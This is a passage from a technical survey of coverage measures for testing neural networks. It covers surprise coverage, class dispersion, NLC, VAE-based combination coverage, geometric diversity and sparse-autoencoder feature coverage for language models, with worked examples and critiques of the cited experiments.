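With $U=2$ and $n=10$, each bucket is 0.2 wide. The photograph with a surprise of 0.5 falls in the third bucket, which holds values above 0.4 and up to 0.6. If it is the only test, surprise coverage is 10%. A test with a surprise above 2 falls in no bucket, so it does not increase coverage.

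The bound is necessary because surprise has no natural upper limit, but choosing it is largely guesswork. Kim and colleagues set it by hand, at 2 for distance-based surprise and from 5 (for one steering network) to 2,000 (for a digit classifier) for likelihood-based surprise. They used 1,000 buckets throughout. With those settings, the 10,000 standard digit tests reached 29.5% likelihood-based coverage and 46.0% distance-based coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised these to 62.0% and 72.3%.

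Such percentages depend heavily on the bound $U$. Five tests with surprises of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 reach five of the ten buckets when $U=2$, so coverage is 50%. If the tester decides that surprises above 1 are irrelevant and sets $U=1$ with the same bucket width, there are only five buckets, and the same five tests give 100% coverage.

Bucket width can even change which of two suites looks better. Yuan and colleagues made one suite of 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs and another with ten times as many copies, then counted how many likelihood-based buckets each suite added to those covered by the training data. The larger suite added more buckets than the smaller one at width 1 (628 versus 423) but fewer at width 10 (69 versus 83). Only the bucket width changed, so a comparison at a single width is weak evidence.

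A more basic limitation is that surprise coverage measures degrees of surprise and not the latent space itself. For a class centred on (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in both coordinates, the points (3, 0) and (−3, 0) lie on opposite sides of the centre, but both have a Mahalanobis surprise of 3 and so share a bucket. If there are ten buckets, a hundred tests spread evenly around the circle of radius 3 would cover only 10% of them, while ten tests on a single straight line out from the centre could cover all ten, despite exploring only one direction.

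Inputs from different classes can also fall into the same bucket. A stop sign and a speed-limit sign that each have a surprise of 0.5 cover the same bucket, even though they lie in quite different parts of the latent space. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping separate buckets for each class, but direction within a class is still lost.

Each test also has only one surprise score, so it can fill at most one bucket. With 1,000 buckets, a suite of 200 tests can cover at most 20% of them. Neuron coverage differs because a single image can activate many neurons. Kim and colleagues note that surprise coverage is therefore less useful for finding redundant tests.

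### Latent Space Class Dispersion

*Latent Space Class Dispersion* proposes a measure of the same name that needs neither buckets nor a bound. For each class, the tester averages the training vectors to find the class centre $\mu_k$. The score for the class is the mean distance of its test inputs from that centre, and the overall score is the mean over all $K$ classes:

$$\mathrm{LSCD}(T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{x\in T_k}\|g(x)-\mu_k\|.$$

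Here $T_k$ contains the tests whose *correct* class is $k$, so the tester needs a label for every test. Distance-based surprise uses the class the network predicts instead. If the network mistakes an 8 for a 3, surprise compares the image with the training images that the network classed as 3s, and may give it a low score. Dispersion compares the image with the centre of the 8s, which is probably far away. A high dispersion score is therefore partly a sign that the network misclassified many tests, which a tester with labels can see more directly by counting the errors.

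A score is meaningful only in comparison with others from the same network. The standard test sets for digits, house numbers and traffic signs scored 25.3, 6.1 and 55.7 on their respective classifiers, but this does not mean the traffic-sign tests were nine times as thorough as the house-number tests. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* recommends comparing the test score with the training data's score. If the two are similar, the tests mostly resemble the training data. In the paper's experiments, images were altered by fuzzing, an automated search that repeatedly changes inputs and keeps the useful results. The resulting sets of mostly misclassified images scored about 57, 11 and 188. Unrecognisable images can also raise the score, so a tester has to check that the inputs are valid.

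Because dispersion is an average, adding a test can lower it. Suppose a class has two tests at distances of 6 and 10 from its centre, giving a score of 8. Adding a test of a typical input, at a distance of 2, lowers the score to (6 + 10 + 2)/3 = 6, even though the suite still contains both original tests. A tester could also raise the score by deleting tests of typical inputs, so dispersion is a poor basis for deciding which tests to keep.

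### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues wanted a measure that used the neurons' exact outputs, accounted for how neurons vary together, and had no settings to tune. Their measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), starts with the variance of each neuron, which is the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. If a neuron gives nearly the same output for every test, its variance is close to zero. NLC also includes the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

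For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, these numbers form a table with $m_l$ rows and $m_l$ columns, the covariance matrix $\Sigma^l$. NLC averages the absolute values of the entries in each layer and adds up the layers:

$$\mathrm{NLC}=\sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\big|\Sigma^l_{ij}\big|.$$

NLC updates its covariance matrix as tests come in, whereas Mahalanobis surprise uses a fixed matrix from the training data. NLC is also faster, taking 4.4 seconds for 10,000 small photographs, compared with 14.3 seconds for Mahalanobis and 432.5 seconds for distance-based surprise coverage.

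Because NLC averages absolute values, it can fall when added tests cover more of the latent space. If two tests produce the latent vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on two neurons, both variances and both covariance entries are 1, so NLC is 4/4 = 1. Adding two tests with vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) extends coverage from two opposite corners of a square to all four, but the covariances cancel to zero and NLC drops to 2/4 = 0.5.

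Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, recommend the determinant of the covariance matrix as a better summary than NLC. The determinant corresponds to the volume over which the vectors spread. In the example above, it rises from 0 to 1 when the two extra tests are added, as it should. It is harder to use in large layers, because it is zero if any neuron's output is constant or if there are no more tests than neurons. A layer of 500 neurons therefore needs at least 501 tests before the determinant can rise above zero. They acknowledge that the determinant also takes longer to compute and shares NLC's other basic problems.

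One of those problems is that NLC adds up all the layers, whose outputs can differ greatly in size. Adding them up avoids having to choose one layer, but in every case the review examined, the last layer accounted for more than 89% of the total. A tester who reports NLC for the whole network is therefore mostly reporting it for the last layer, and would do better to give a separate figure for each layer.

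### Properties that a coverage measure needs

The review's main objection is that NLC isn't a coverage measure at all. It tests NLC against three properties that statement coverage has in ordinary software:

- Coverage never falls when the tester adds tests. If every test in suite $X$ is also in suite $Y$, then $f(X)\le f(Y)$.
- Coverage does not depend on the order of the tests.
- Coverage has a known maximum, so a tester can set a goal and decide when to stop.

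Measures that count fixed targets have these properties automatically. A bucket or cell stays covered once a test has reached it. The order of the tests doesn't change which targets are reached, and the number reached can't exceed the total number of targets.

NLC lacks the first property. Suppose one neuron outputs +10 and −10 for two tests, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. The larger suite still contains both extreme tests, and the new ones might be important borderline cases, so it makes little sense to call the larger suite less thorough.

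Because variance can fall, Yuan and colleagues update the score only when it increases, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In the example, the program would discard the second pair of tests and keep the score at 100. If it processed the same two pairs in the opposite order, the outputs +5 and −5 would give a variance of 25, and +10 and −10 would then raise it to 62.5, which would be the final score.

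To find out whether this matters in practice, the reviewers computed NLC for three image classifiers, each in one version for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and one for ImageNet. Across 20 shuffles of each test set, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Without shuffling, the score was identical every time, so the order of the tests caused the variation.

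These are the extremes of 20 runs, so a typical difference between two orders would be smaller. A gap of a few percent between two suites on ImageNet could still come entirely from the order of the stored files. Jinhan Kim led both the review and the 2018 work on surprise coverage, which Yuan and colleagues had criticised, so the reviewers had a stake in the dispute. However, the argument about variance is simple arithmetic that anyone can check.

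The reviewers found no other measure that failed in the way NLC does, but a similar order effect occurs in Odena and Goodfellow's method, which counts only vectors more than a set distance from every stored one. For example, suppose the distance is 3 and three tests have one-dimensional latent vectors of 0, 4 and 2. In that order, the first two count as new and the third doesn't, so the total is two. If the test at 2 comes first, the other two are within 3 of it, so the total is one.

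Surprise coverage has all three properties only if the tester fixes the bound $U$ in advance. For example, the five tests with surprises from 0.1 to 0.9 fill all five buckets when $U=1$. If the tester adds a test with a surprise of 5, resets $U$ to 5, the new maximum, and keeps five buckets, each bucket becomes 1 wide. The original tests are then all in the first bucket and the new one is in the last, so coverage falls from 100% to 40%.

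| Measure | Never falls when tests are added | Does not depend on order | Has a known maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of cells in a fixed grid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surprise coverage with a fixed bound and buckets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surprise coverage with the bound reset to the suite's highest surprise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Count of stored vectors more than a set distance apart | Yes, if the new tests run last | No | No |
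| Latent Space Class Dispersion | No | Yes | No |
| NLC, computed over the whole suite | No | Yes | No |
| NLC, counting only increases | Yes, if the new tests run last | No | No |

Even a poor coverage measure can have all three properties. The number of tests in a suite, capped at 1,000, never falls as tests are added, doesn't depend on their order and has a known maximum, but it doesn't measure what the tests contain. Surprise coverage also has all three properties, yet it gives a circle of tests the same score as a single point on that circle. The properties rule out measures that would mislead a tester about progress, but a measure that has them may still set a target that isn't worth reaching.

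Yuan and colleagues argue that a measure for neural networks doesn't need a maximum. They reason that a network can always make further mistakes, so no score should imply that testing is complete, and developers should push NLC as high as they can. This defence is reasonable when a program is generating tests, because the program only has to compare candidates with one another. Kim and colleagues concede in their review that NLC is useful for this purpose, apart from the problem of falling scores.

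Automated test generation often works without a count of targets. In the experiments by Vekariya and colleagues, the program altered an image and kept the result if its surprise score or its distance from its class centre was greater than that of the image it came from. The search ran for at most 15,000 rounds, so it did not need a maximum score either. Speed matters more in such a search because the program computes the score repeatedly. Averaged over four image datasets, a run took 128 minutes with class dispersion, 148 with likelihood-based surprise and 152 with Mahalanobis surprise. With DeepGauge's count of neuron output sections, it took more than two days.

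The defence is much weaker when a person has to decide whether a test suite is good enough. A project manager cannot tell from an NLC of 1,051 whether the team should collect more images, whereas 50% surprise coverage at least means that half of the chosen buckets are empty. Even in ordinary software, 100% coverage is often impractical, but a team that knows the maximum can agree on a realistic target below it.

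### Repeating the measurement

Since the results depend so much on the settings, one figure from one layer is not very informative. A tester comparing two suites can compute the measure in an early, a middle and a late layer, with several bucket widths in each. If suite A has higher coverage than suite B in almost all of these settings, the comparison is fairly reliable. If A has higher coverage in the early layers and B in the late ones, neither suite is better overall. The tester should then report both results, because averaging the layers would hide the disagreement, and look at what the two suites contain.

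Training is another source of variation because it starts from random values, so two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights. Weiss and colleagues trained 100 copies of a digit classifier and used surprise to detect adversarial images in each. The detection score varied from 88% to 96% between copies with likelihood-based surprise, but by only about 2 percentage points with distance-based surprise. They recommend averaging likelihood-based surprise over several independently trained networks.

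This advice needs some adapting for coverage, because the experiment used one small dataset and measured detection, so it doesn't show how much a coverage percentage would vary. An average over several networks also doesn't give the coverage of the network that will be used, which is the one that matters. The tester should report that network's own coverage and use the other copies to judge how large a difference must be to be meaningful. If coverage of the same suite varies between 60% and 68% across ten copies, a rise from 62% to 65% after retraining is no reason to think that the tests have become more thorough.

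## Measuring indirect coverage with a separate model

A grid of cells is impractical in a layer of 500 neurons, but it can work in the latent space of a VAE, because whoever trains the VAE chooses the number of coordinates. With 7 coordinates and 5 intervals each, the grid has 78,125 cells, which a computer can easily track.

Two methods build on this idea. Byun and Rayadurgam proposed Manifold Combination Coverage, and Byun and colleagues later defined it formally. A manifold here is the low-dimensional surface on which realistic images lie within the much larger space of all possible images. Dola and colleagues changed several parts of the method and called the result Input Distribution Coverage.

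| | Manifold Combination Coverage | Input Distribution Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that count | All | Only tests that look realistic to a filter |
| Coordinates used | All | Only those that carry information about the images |
| Intervals | Each holds an equal share of the training data | Each holds an equal share of a standard bell curve |
| What is counted | Full cells | Combinations of a few coordinates at a time |
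| Main settings | 7 coordinates, 5 or 6 intervals | 4 to 63 coordinates, 20 intervals, combinations of 3 |

Byun and colleagues illustrate their method with a VAE that has two latent coordinates, each divided into ten intervals, which gives 100 cells. They encoded 45 images of handwritten digits, leaving out all 2s and 6s. The images fell in only 34 cells because similar images shared a cell. To see what the empty cells might stand for, they ran points from those cells through the VAE's decoder. Some of the points decoded to 2s and 6s, and a point near the zeros decoded to a zero in a new style.

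The tested network usually has no decoder, so testers cannot get this kind of picture with direct coverage. But a decoder produces an image for any point, even one in a cell that no real photograph would map to, so a tester still has to judge whether the image is realistic.

### Training the VAE and checking its images

The VAE's training images should represent the intended use of the tested network. Testers usually use the network's own training data. They also have to choose the number of coordinates. Byun and colleagues suggest searching for the number that minimises the VAE's training loss, then reducing it if the grid becomes too large for the testing budget. More coordinates can represent finer details, but they also increase the number of cells. With 5 intervals per coordinate, going from 7 coordinates to 10 raises the number of cells from 78,125 to about 9.8 million. A suite of 10,000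 tests could reach at most 12.8% of the smaller grid and about 0.1% of the larger one.

The next step is to encode and decode images that the VAE has not seen in training, and compare the results with the originals. If the number on an 80 km/h sign becomes a grey smear, the latent vector probably doesn't represent the number well, and coverage will not show whether the suite contains different speed limits. The average error over all pixels is too coarse to reveal this, so it is better to have a person, or a classifier known to be accurate, read the sign in both versions.

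A good realism score isn't enough to show that a VAE rebuilds its inputs correctly either. Byun and Rayadurgam judged one of their VAEs by its Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of images. Their VAE scored well, but so could one that rebuilds an 8 as a sharp, realistic 3.

Shrinking the images before training also loses detail. In an ImageNet experiment, Dola and colleagues trained a VAE on images of 32 by 32 pixels, while the classifiers under test used 224 by 224. The VAE's images had 2% as many pixels, so any detail lost at that size cannot affect coverage, even if the classifiers depend on it.

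### Removing unrealistic tests

An encoder maps any image, including random noise, to a latent vector that falls in some cell. Manifold Combination Coverage therefore counts the noise as a test of that cell.

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa used a VAE to check tests from three generators, and it classified an average of 42% of them as invalid.

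Input Distribution Coverage therefore applies two filters. The main one, likelihood regret, measures how much an image's probability under a trained VAE rises when the encoder is trained a little further on that image alone. The probability rises only slightly for an ordinary image, because the encoder already handles it well, but rises a lot for a strange one. To set the limit, the tester mixes valid images with obviously foreign ones, such as clothes among digits, and finds the value that best separates them.

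The other filter uses distance from the origin of the latent space. VAE training pushes the distribution of each coordinate towards a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a space with five such coordinates, 99.99% of points lie in a shell between 0.25 and 5.22 from the origin. Dola and colleagues ignore tests whose vectors fall outside this shell. The tester can include more unusual inputs by raising the 99.99% threshold.

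*TEASMA* credits Input Distribution Coverage with avoiding the inflation caused by invalid tests. It does so by design, since a rejected test can't increase coverage, but the benefit depends on the filters' accuracy. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, a simpler VAE filter wrongly rejected 0.3% of digits and wrongly accepted 1.4% of pictures of clothes. The corresponding rates were 2.4% for photographs of house numbers and 6.2% for photographs of animals and vehicles. These image sets are fairly easy to tell apart, so the results are little evidence of how a filter would treat a badly written digit or a sign half covered in snow.

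A filter can accept invalid inputs or reject valid ones. A VAE trained on animals and vehicles can assign higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to images like those it was trained on, so a filter based on probability alone would accept the house numbers. Rejecting rare but valid inputs is worse for a tester. If the training data contain no signs at night, the filter may treat night photographs as invalid, and a team that collects some would see no increase in coverage. The tester can spot this by looking through the rejected tests. Any that a person considers valid should stay in the test suite, even though they do not count towards coverage.

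Comparing filters can also reveal doubtful cases. On 2,000 generated tests for a classifier of small photographs, likelihood regret accepted 1,686, a method based on image complexity accepted 1,845, and ODIN accepted 1,628. The filters disagreed on some tests, but nobody had labelled the tests as valid or invalid, so the comparison doesn't establish which filter is best.

Likelihood regret is also slow because it retrains the encoder for every test. It took about 2 hours and 17 minutes for 10,000 digit images, while encoding them with a simple VAE took under two seconds. In one case, using ODIN instead cut the total time from 11,047 seconds to 893. But ODIN uses a classifier's outputs. If that classifier is the network being tested, retraining it could change which tests count, and coverage would no longer be independent of the network.

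### Choosing the coordinates and intervals

A VAE may not need all its coordinates. For each image, the encoder gives every coordinate a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the difference between that distribution and a standard bell curve is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

If a coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 for every image, the difference is 0 and the coordinate carries no information. With mean 1 and variance 0.1, the difference is 1.2. Dola and colleagues average the difference over many images and drop any coordinate whose average is below 0.01. They chose this limit by inspecting VAEs for three datasets and advise repeating the inspection for new data.

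In their VAE for pictures of clothes, with 20 intervals per coordinate, almost every picture fell in the two middle intervals of one coordinate, and they dropped that coordinate. They kept another coordinate even though 9 of its 20 intervals contained hardly any pictures. One-fifth of all three-way combinations of the VAE's 15 informative coordinates include this one, so about 9% of all targets are practically unreachable. This limits even an excellent test suite to a score of about 91%.

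The next step is to divide each remaining coordinate into intervals. Input Distribution Coverage uses intervals with equal probability under the standard normal distribution. For four intervals, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, so the latent vector (−1.2, 0.3, 0.9) falls in intervals 1, 3 and 4. Manifold Combination Coverage instead chooses cuts that divide the training data equally, because a VAE never matches the normal distribution exactly. For example, if a coordinate is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.5, the fixed cuts leave about 9% of the images in each outer interval. Cuts based on the data, at about −0.34, 0 and 0.34, would put 25% in each interval.

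However, cuts based on the data make uninformative coordinates harder to notice. If all the images lie between −0.01 and 0.01 on a coordinate, the cuts divide that range into equal parts, and meaningless variation may put two almost identical photographs in different cells. A tester who uses Manifold Combination Coverage would therefore benefit from adding the check for uninformative coordinates.

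The coordinates can also be entangled, meaning that one feature affects several coordinates or that one coordinate mixes several features. If two coordinates always rise and fall together and each is divided into three intervals, there are nine possible pairs of intervals. Images can reach only three of these pairs, so adding more images won't cover the other six. Some VAEs, such as the β-TCVAE and FactorVAE that Dola and colleagues used, are trained with an extra penalty to make the coordinates less dependent on one another, but some dependence usually remains.

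A tester can check for this problem by measuring the training data's coverage. If tens of thousands of training images leave a combination empty, either no image can reach it or the training data lack such images too. In Byun and Rayadurgam's digit experiment, the training set reached 88.8% of the 6,561 combinations, so it is more useful to compare the test images' 83.6% with that figure than with 100%.

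Some newer VAEs don't need intervals. A vector-quantised VAE replaces continuous latent vectors with entries from a learned list, the codebook, as *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) explains. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* uses the same kind of model. Both papers use it to generate tests, but a tester could in principle count the codebook entries that a suite reaches.

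### Counting t-way combinations

Manifold Combination Coverage counts every full cell, so the total is $k^d$ for $d$ coordinates with $k$ intervals each. Dola and colleagues note that this total is on the order of $10^{81}$ for some of their VAEs, one of which has 63 informative coordinates with 20 intervals each.

They avoid this by counting t-way combinations, a technique from ordinary software testing. A t-way combination is one choice of interval for each of $t$ coordinates, whatever the other coordinates are. There are

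$$\binom{d}{t}k^t$$

of them. Take four coordinates with three intervals each. The grid has $3^4=81$ full cells. There are six ways to choose two of the four coordinates, and each pair of coordinates has nine combinations of intervals, so the number of 2-way (or pairwise) combinations is only 54.

One test covers six of the 54, one for each pair of coordinates. At least nine tests are necessary to cover them all, and these nine are enough:

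| Test | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Any two columns of the table contain each of the nine pairs exactly once. The suite therefore has 100% pairwise coverage, but it reaches only 9 of the 81 full cells, or 11%.

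Pairwise counting misses failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose interval 1 of the first coordinate means a dark image, interval 1 of the second means a small sign, and interval 2 of the third means some glare. The suite contains a dark image of a small sign (test 1), a dark image with some glare (test 2) and a small sign with some glare (test 4), but no test combines all three. If the classifier fails only on that combination, all nine tests can pass.

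Counting 3-way combinations would reveal the gap, because the nine tests cover only 36 of the 108, or 33%. A higher $t$ gives a stricter measure but requires more tests. Dola and colleagues use $t=3$ and 20 intervals in most of their experiments. Any three coordinates then have 8,000 combinations of intervals, and each test covers one of them. Full coverage therefore takes at least 8,000 tests, and a suite of 1,000 can cover at most 12.5%.

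Dola and colleagues also exclude combinations that no point in the shell can have. This exclusion matters a lot for full cells. If each of a vector's 63 coordinates is in one of the two middle intervals, the vector is at most 1 from the origin, while the shell begins at about 5. For small $t$, excluding them changes little, because the other coordinates can still bring the vector into the shell.

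Their paper gives a small example using dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes on a black background, and a test suite of four images. The filter rejects one image, which is entirely black. Five of the VAE's ten coordinates carry no information. The other five have four intervals each, so there are 20 targets for $t=1$. The three accepted images reach 11 targets, so coverage is 55%. Two more latent vectors, chosen to include the nine missing intervals, raise coverage to 100%, and the decoder turns them into new test images. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) developed this idea into a test generator called CIT4DNN.

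### Whether the count reflects variety

A useful measure should rise more when a tester adds new kinds of input than when they add more of the same. Dola and colleagues tested this on dSprites, because its makers generated the images from known features. The dataset combines 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations, and 32 positions in each direction into 737,280 images. The VAEs had five informative coordinates with ten intervals each, which gives 10,000 possible 3-way combinations.

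In one comparison, the starting suite contained shapes of only two sizes and had a median coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised the median to 70.9%. Adding about 221,000 images of the first two sizes instead raised it only to 63.2%. Adding variety increased coverage more than adding quantity in 585 of the experiment's 750 comparisons (78%).

The effect was clear for shape, size and both positions, but the test failed for rotation. Dola and colleagues suspect this is because some rotations produce identical images. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so many of the 40 rotations add nothing that a VAE could detect. This suggests that the measure responds to variety in the images, not to the features a tester has in mind. The experiment is good evidence for simple shapes, but photographs have many more features, and nobody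 knows all of them.

Another experiment compared Input Distribution Coverage with six measures computed from the tested network: neuron coverage, three counts from DeepGauge, and likelihood-based and distance-based surprise coverage. Dola and colleagues started with the full test sets for digits, clothes and small photographs, and added batches of 1,000 generated tests, such as rotated or blurred images. They removed unrealistic tests and recorded how much each measure rose.

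Input Distribution Coverage rose by less than 1 percentage point in 5 of 25 cases, compared with 8 for distance-based surprise coverage and 19 for DeepGauge's count of neurons pushed above their training maximum. Input Distribution Coverage was significantly more sensitive than the other four measures, but not significantly more sensitive than these two. On the small photographs, distance-based surprise coverage rose more than Input Distribution Coverage in seven of nine cases.

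The comparison somewhat favours Input Distribution Coverage. Dola and colleagues chose 20 intervals so that the original test sets would reach no more than 80% coverage, which left room for an increase, but they used settings from earlier work for the other measures. It is also debatable whether a bigger increase is better. If a slightly blurred photograph is nearly a copy of the original, a good measure should hardly change.

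Dola and colleagues also compared coverage with the mutation score, the share of deliberately damaged copies of a network that a test suite tells apart from the original. They split two test sets by a visible feature:

| Tests | Mutation score | 3-way coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Digits tilted left | 100% | 36.3% |
| Digits tilted right | 93.3% | 32.8% |
| All digits | 100% | 59.3% |
| Footwear and bags | 91.9% | 25.2% |
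| Clothing | 80.6% | 36.7% |
| Footwear, bags and clothing | 100% | 57.0% |

The left-tilted digits had a perfect mutation score, although they included no right-tilted digits. Each part had much lower coverage than the full set. Some of that difference comes from each part having fewer tests, and the experiment did not compare the parts with random samples of the same size.

The main evidence of this kind for Manifold Combination Coverage concerns class labels. Byun and Rayadurgam measured how closely the targets a digit reaches are related to its label, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1. The VAE's cells scored 0.83, compared with 0.13 for neuron coverage. In later work by Byun and colleagues, test suites selected for Manifold Combination Coverage matched the training data's distribution of steering angles more closely than random suites did. They scored between 0.76 and 0.81, where 1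 is a perfect match, while random suites scored about 0.64. These scores don't measure whether such suites also find more failures.

### How much the result depends on the VAE

The coverage percentage for the same tests can vary widely depending on which VAE measures it. Dola and colleagues trained four VAEs on each of three datasets and measured random test suites of 1,000 to 10,000 images. On every dataset, the Two-Stage VAE gave the highest coverage and the two β-TCVAEs were among the lowest. The Two-Stage VAE's vectors also matched the standard bell curve best, so more of them would have reached the outer intervals.

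Coverage percentages measured with different VAEs can't be compared directly, because the total number of combinations depends on how many informative coordinates the VAE has. For the small photographs, each β-TCVAE had 11 and the Two-Stage VAE had 63. With 20 intervals per coordinate, that makes about 1.3 million 3-way combinations for each β-TCVAE and 318 million for the Two-Stage VAE. A team that changes its VAE therefore has to measure all its earlier suites again.

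Training the same VAE twice can also change the measured coverage. One run may put brightness in coordinate 1, and another may spread it across coordinates 2 and 5. In the dSprites experiment, Dola and colleagues trained each VAE ten times, and the advantage of adding variety was largely consistent across runs. They therefore trained each VAE only once for the other datasets, so they did not measure how much coverage varies between runs on photographs.

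As with direct coverage, a tester should repeat any comparison of two suites with several trained copies. The tester should also check the descriptions of the gaps across copies, since a gap that appears in only one may be a quirk of that copy.

### Geometric diversity from a pretrained encoder

A tester who doesn't want to train a VAE can use an existing image model. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) took latent vectors from VGG-16, a network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. They rescaled each coordinate to between 0 and 1, then measured the geometric diversity of a test suite.

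Let $V$ be a table with one row for each test's latent vector. Multiplying $V$ by its own transpose gives a square table that holds the similarity of every pair of tests, calculated as the dot product of their vectors. Geometric diversity is the determinant of that table:

$$G=\det(VV^\top).$$

For two vectors of length 1 with an angle $\theta$ between them, this is

$$G=\det\begin{pmatrix}1&\cos\theta\\ \cos\theta&1\end{pmatrix}=1-\cos^2\theta.$$

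If the two vectors are at 90 degrees, the score is 1. At 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5 and the score is 0.75. If the vectors are identical, the score is 0. $G$ is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span, and for more tests it is the corresponding squared volume.

A single duplicate reduces the score of a whole suite to 0, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues remove duplicates first. If all the vectors have length 1, adding a near-duplicate at an angle of 5 degrees to an existing test cuts the score by more than 99%. The score is also 0 whenever there are more tests than coordinates, because the vectors can't all be linearly independent. For a larger suite, Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest using a layer of VGG-16 with more neurons. The determinant of the covariance matrix, used for direct measurement, instead requires more tests than neurons.

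To check whether geometric diversity reflects variety, Aghababaeyan and colleagues took sets of 100 images from a single class and replaced more and more of them with images from other classes, until all ten classes were present. The score rose with every class they added. A simpler measure based on standard deviations followed the same trend less steadily. A third measure, based on how well the data compresses, barely changed and took about an hour to compute for each set. The experiment varied only the number of classes, so it doesn't show whether the score would reflect differences in lighting or viewing angle within one class.

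Geometric diversity measures how different the tests are from one another, regardless of where they lie in the latent space. It is not a form of coverage, because it has no set of targets. For example, a suite with the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) scores 1, and so does a suite with (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), although the two lie in different parts of the space. The score therefore cannot be used to detect that each suite is missing what the other contains.

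The score can also fall when a tester adds a useful test. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) score 1. Adding (0.6, 0, 0.8), which points mostly in a new direction, reduces the score to 0.64. A tester should therefore compare scores only between suites of the same size, for example when choosing which 200 of 10,000 unlabelled photographs to label. They need a measure with defined targets, such as the cells or combinations of a VAE, to find out which kinds of photograph are still missing.

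## Measuring coverage for language models

An image classifier usually takes pictures of one size, and a given layer produces one latent vector for each picture. A language model takes text of almost any length, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a latent vector for every token in every layer. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore gives 20 latent vectors per layer, which the tester has to combine into one result for the prompt before measuring coverage.

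Testers usually take either the average or the maximum of a neuron's outputs over the tokens. If a neuron outputs 8 on one token of a 20-token prompt and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.4 and its maximum is 8. Averaging can hide the effect of one important word in a long prompt. With the maximum, longer prompts are more likely to activate a neuron by accident because they have more tokens.

Language models also have a much wider range of uses than a traffic-sign classifier, which chooses between a few dozen answers. People ask chatbots for recipes, legal advice and computer code. Distance-based surprise compares a test with training inputs of the same predicted class, so it can't be applied to open-ended answers, which don't fall into classes.

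### Older measures on language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied neuron coverage and similar measures to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They averaged each neuron's output over the tokens. They left out any measure whose computation grows exponentially, such as counting t-way combinations of neurons, because these models are so large.

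In BERT, a Google model from 2018, 5,000 ordinary texts activated 99.9% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.5, so simple neuron coverage had almost no room to increase.

They then tested whether coverage rises more when a model makes errors, by misspelling words in texts that the models had classified correctly. In one question, changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. On average, adding texts with misspellings that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.28 percentage points more than adding texts with harmless misspellings. In models of the GPT-2 and Llama type, DeepGauge's measure of neurons outside their training range rose by 22.1 points with the texts that caused errors and 21.6 points with the harmless ones, so nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new.

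The measures were better at detecting variety. In 26 of 33 combinations of measure and model type, coverage rose as the texts became more spread out, and in 30 of 33 it rose as the classes became more balanced. But even when a measure shows that variety is lacking, a tester can't tell from an uncovered neuron what kind of prompt to add, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

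### Sparse autoencoders and feature coverage

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites a latent vector as a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. If $x$ is the latent vector of one token, a common version computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW),\qquad \hat x=zW^\top,$$

where $z$ holds the features and $\hat x$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ from them. Training adjusts the weights $W$ to minimise

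$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term pushes most features to zero. Other versions keep the $K$ largest features and set the rest to zero. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies an SAE of this kind to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The SAE turns the 4,096 numbers for each token into 65,536 features, at most 20 of which are active.

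Training doesn't name the features, so researchers collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and usually ask another language model to summarise what the passages have in common. One feature in Li and colleagues' SAE responded to questions about robbery and burglary, and another to the word "According".

Feature coverage is the share of relevant features that a set of prompts activates. Let $F$ be the set of relevant features, and let $g_i(x)$ now be the highest activation of feature $i$ on any token of prompt $x$. For a threshold $\delta$, the coverage of a test suite $T$ is

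$$\frac{|\{i\in F: g_i(x)>\delta\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|F|}.$$

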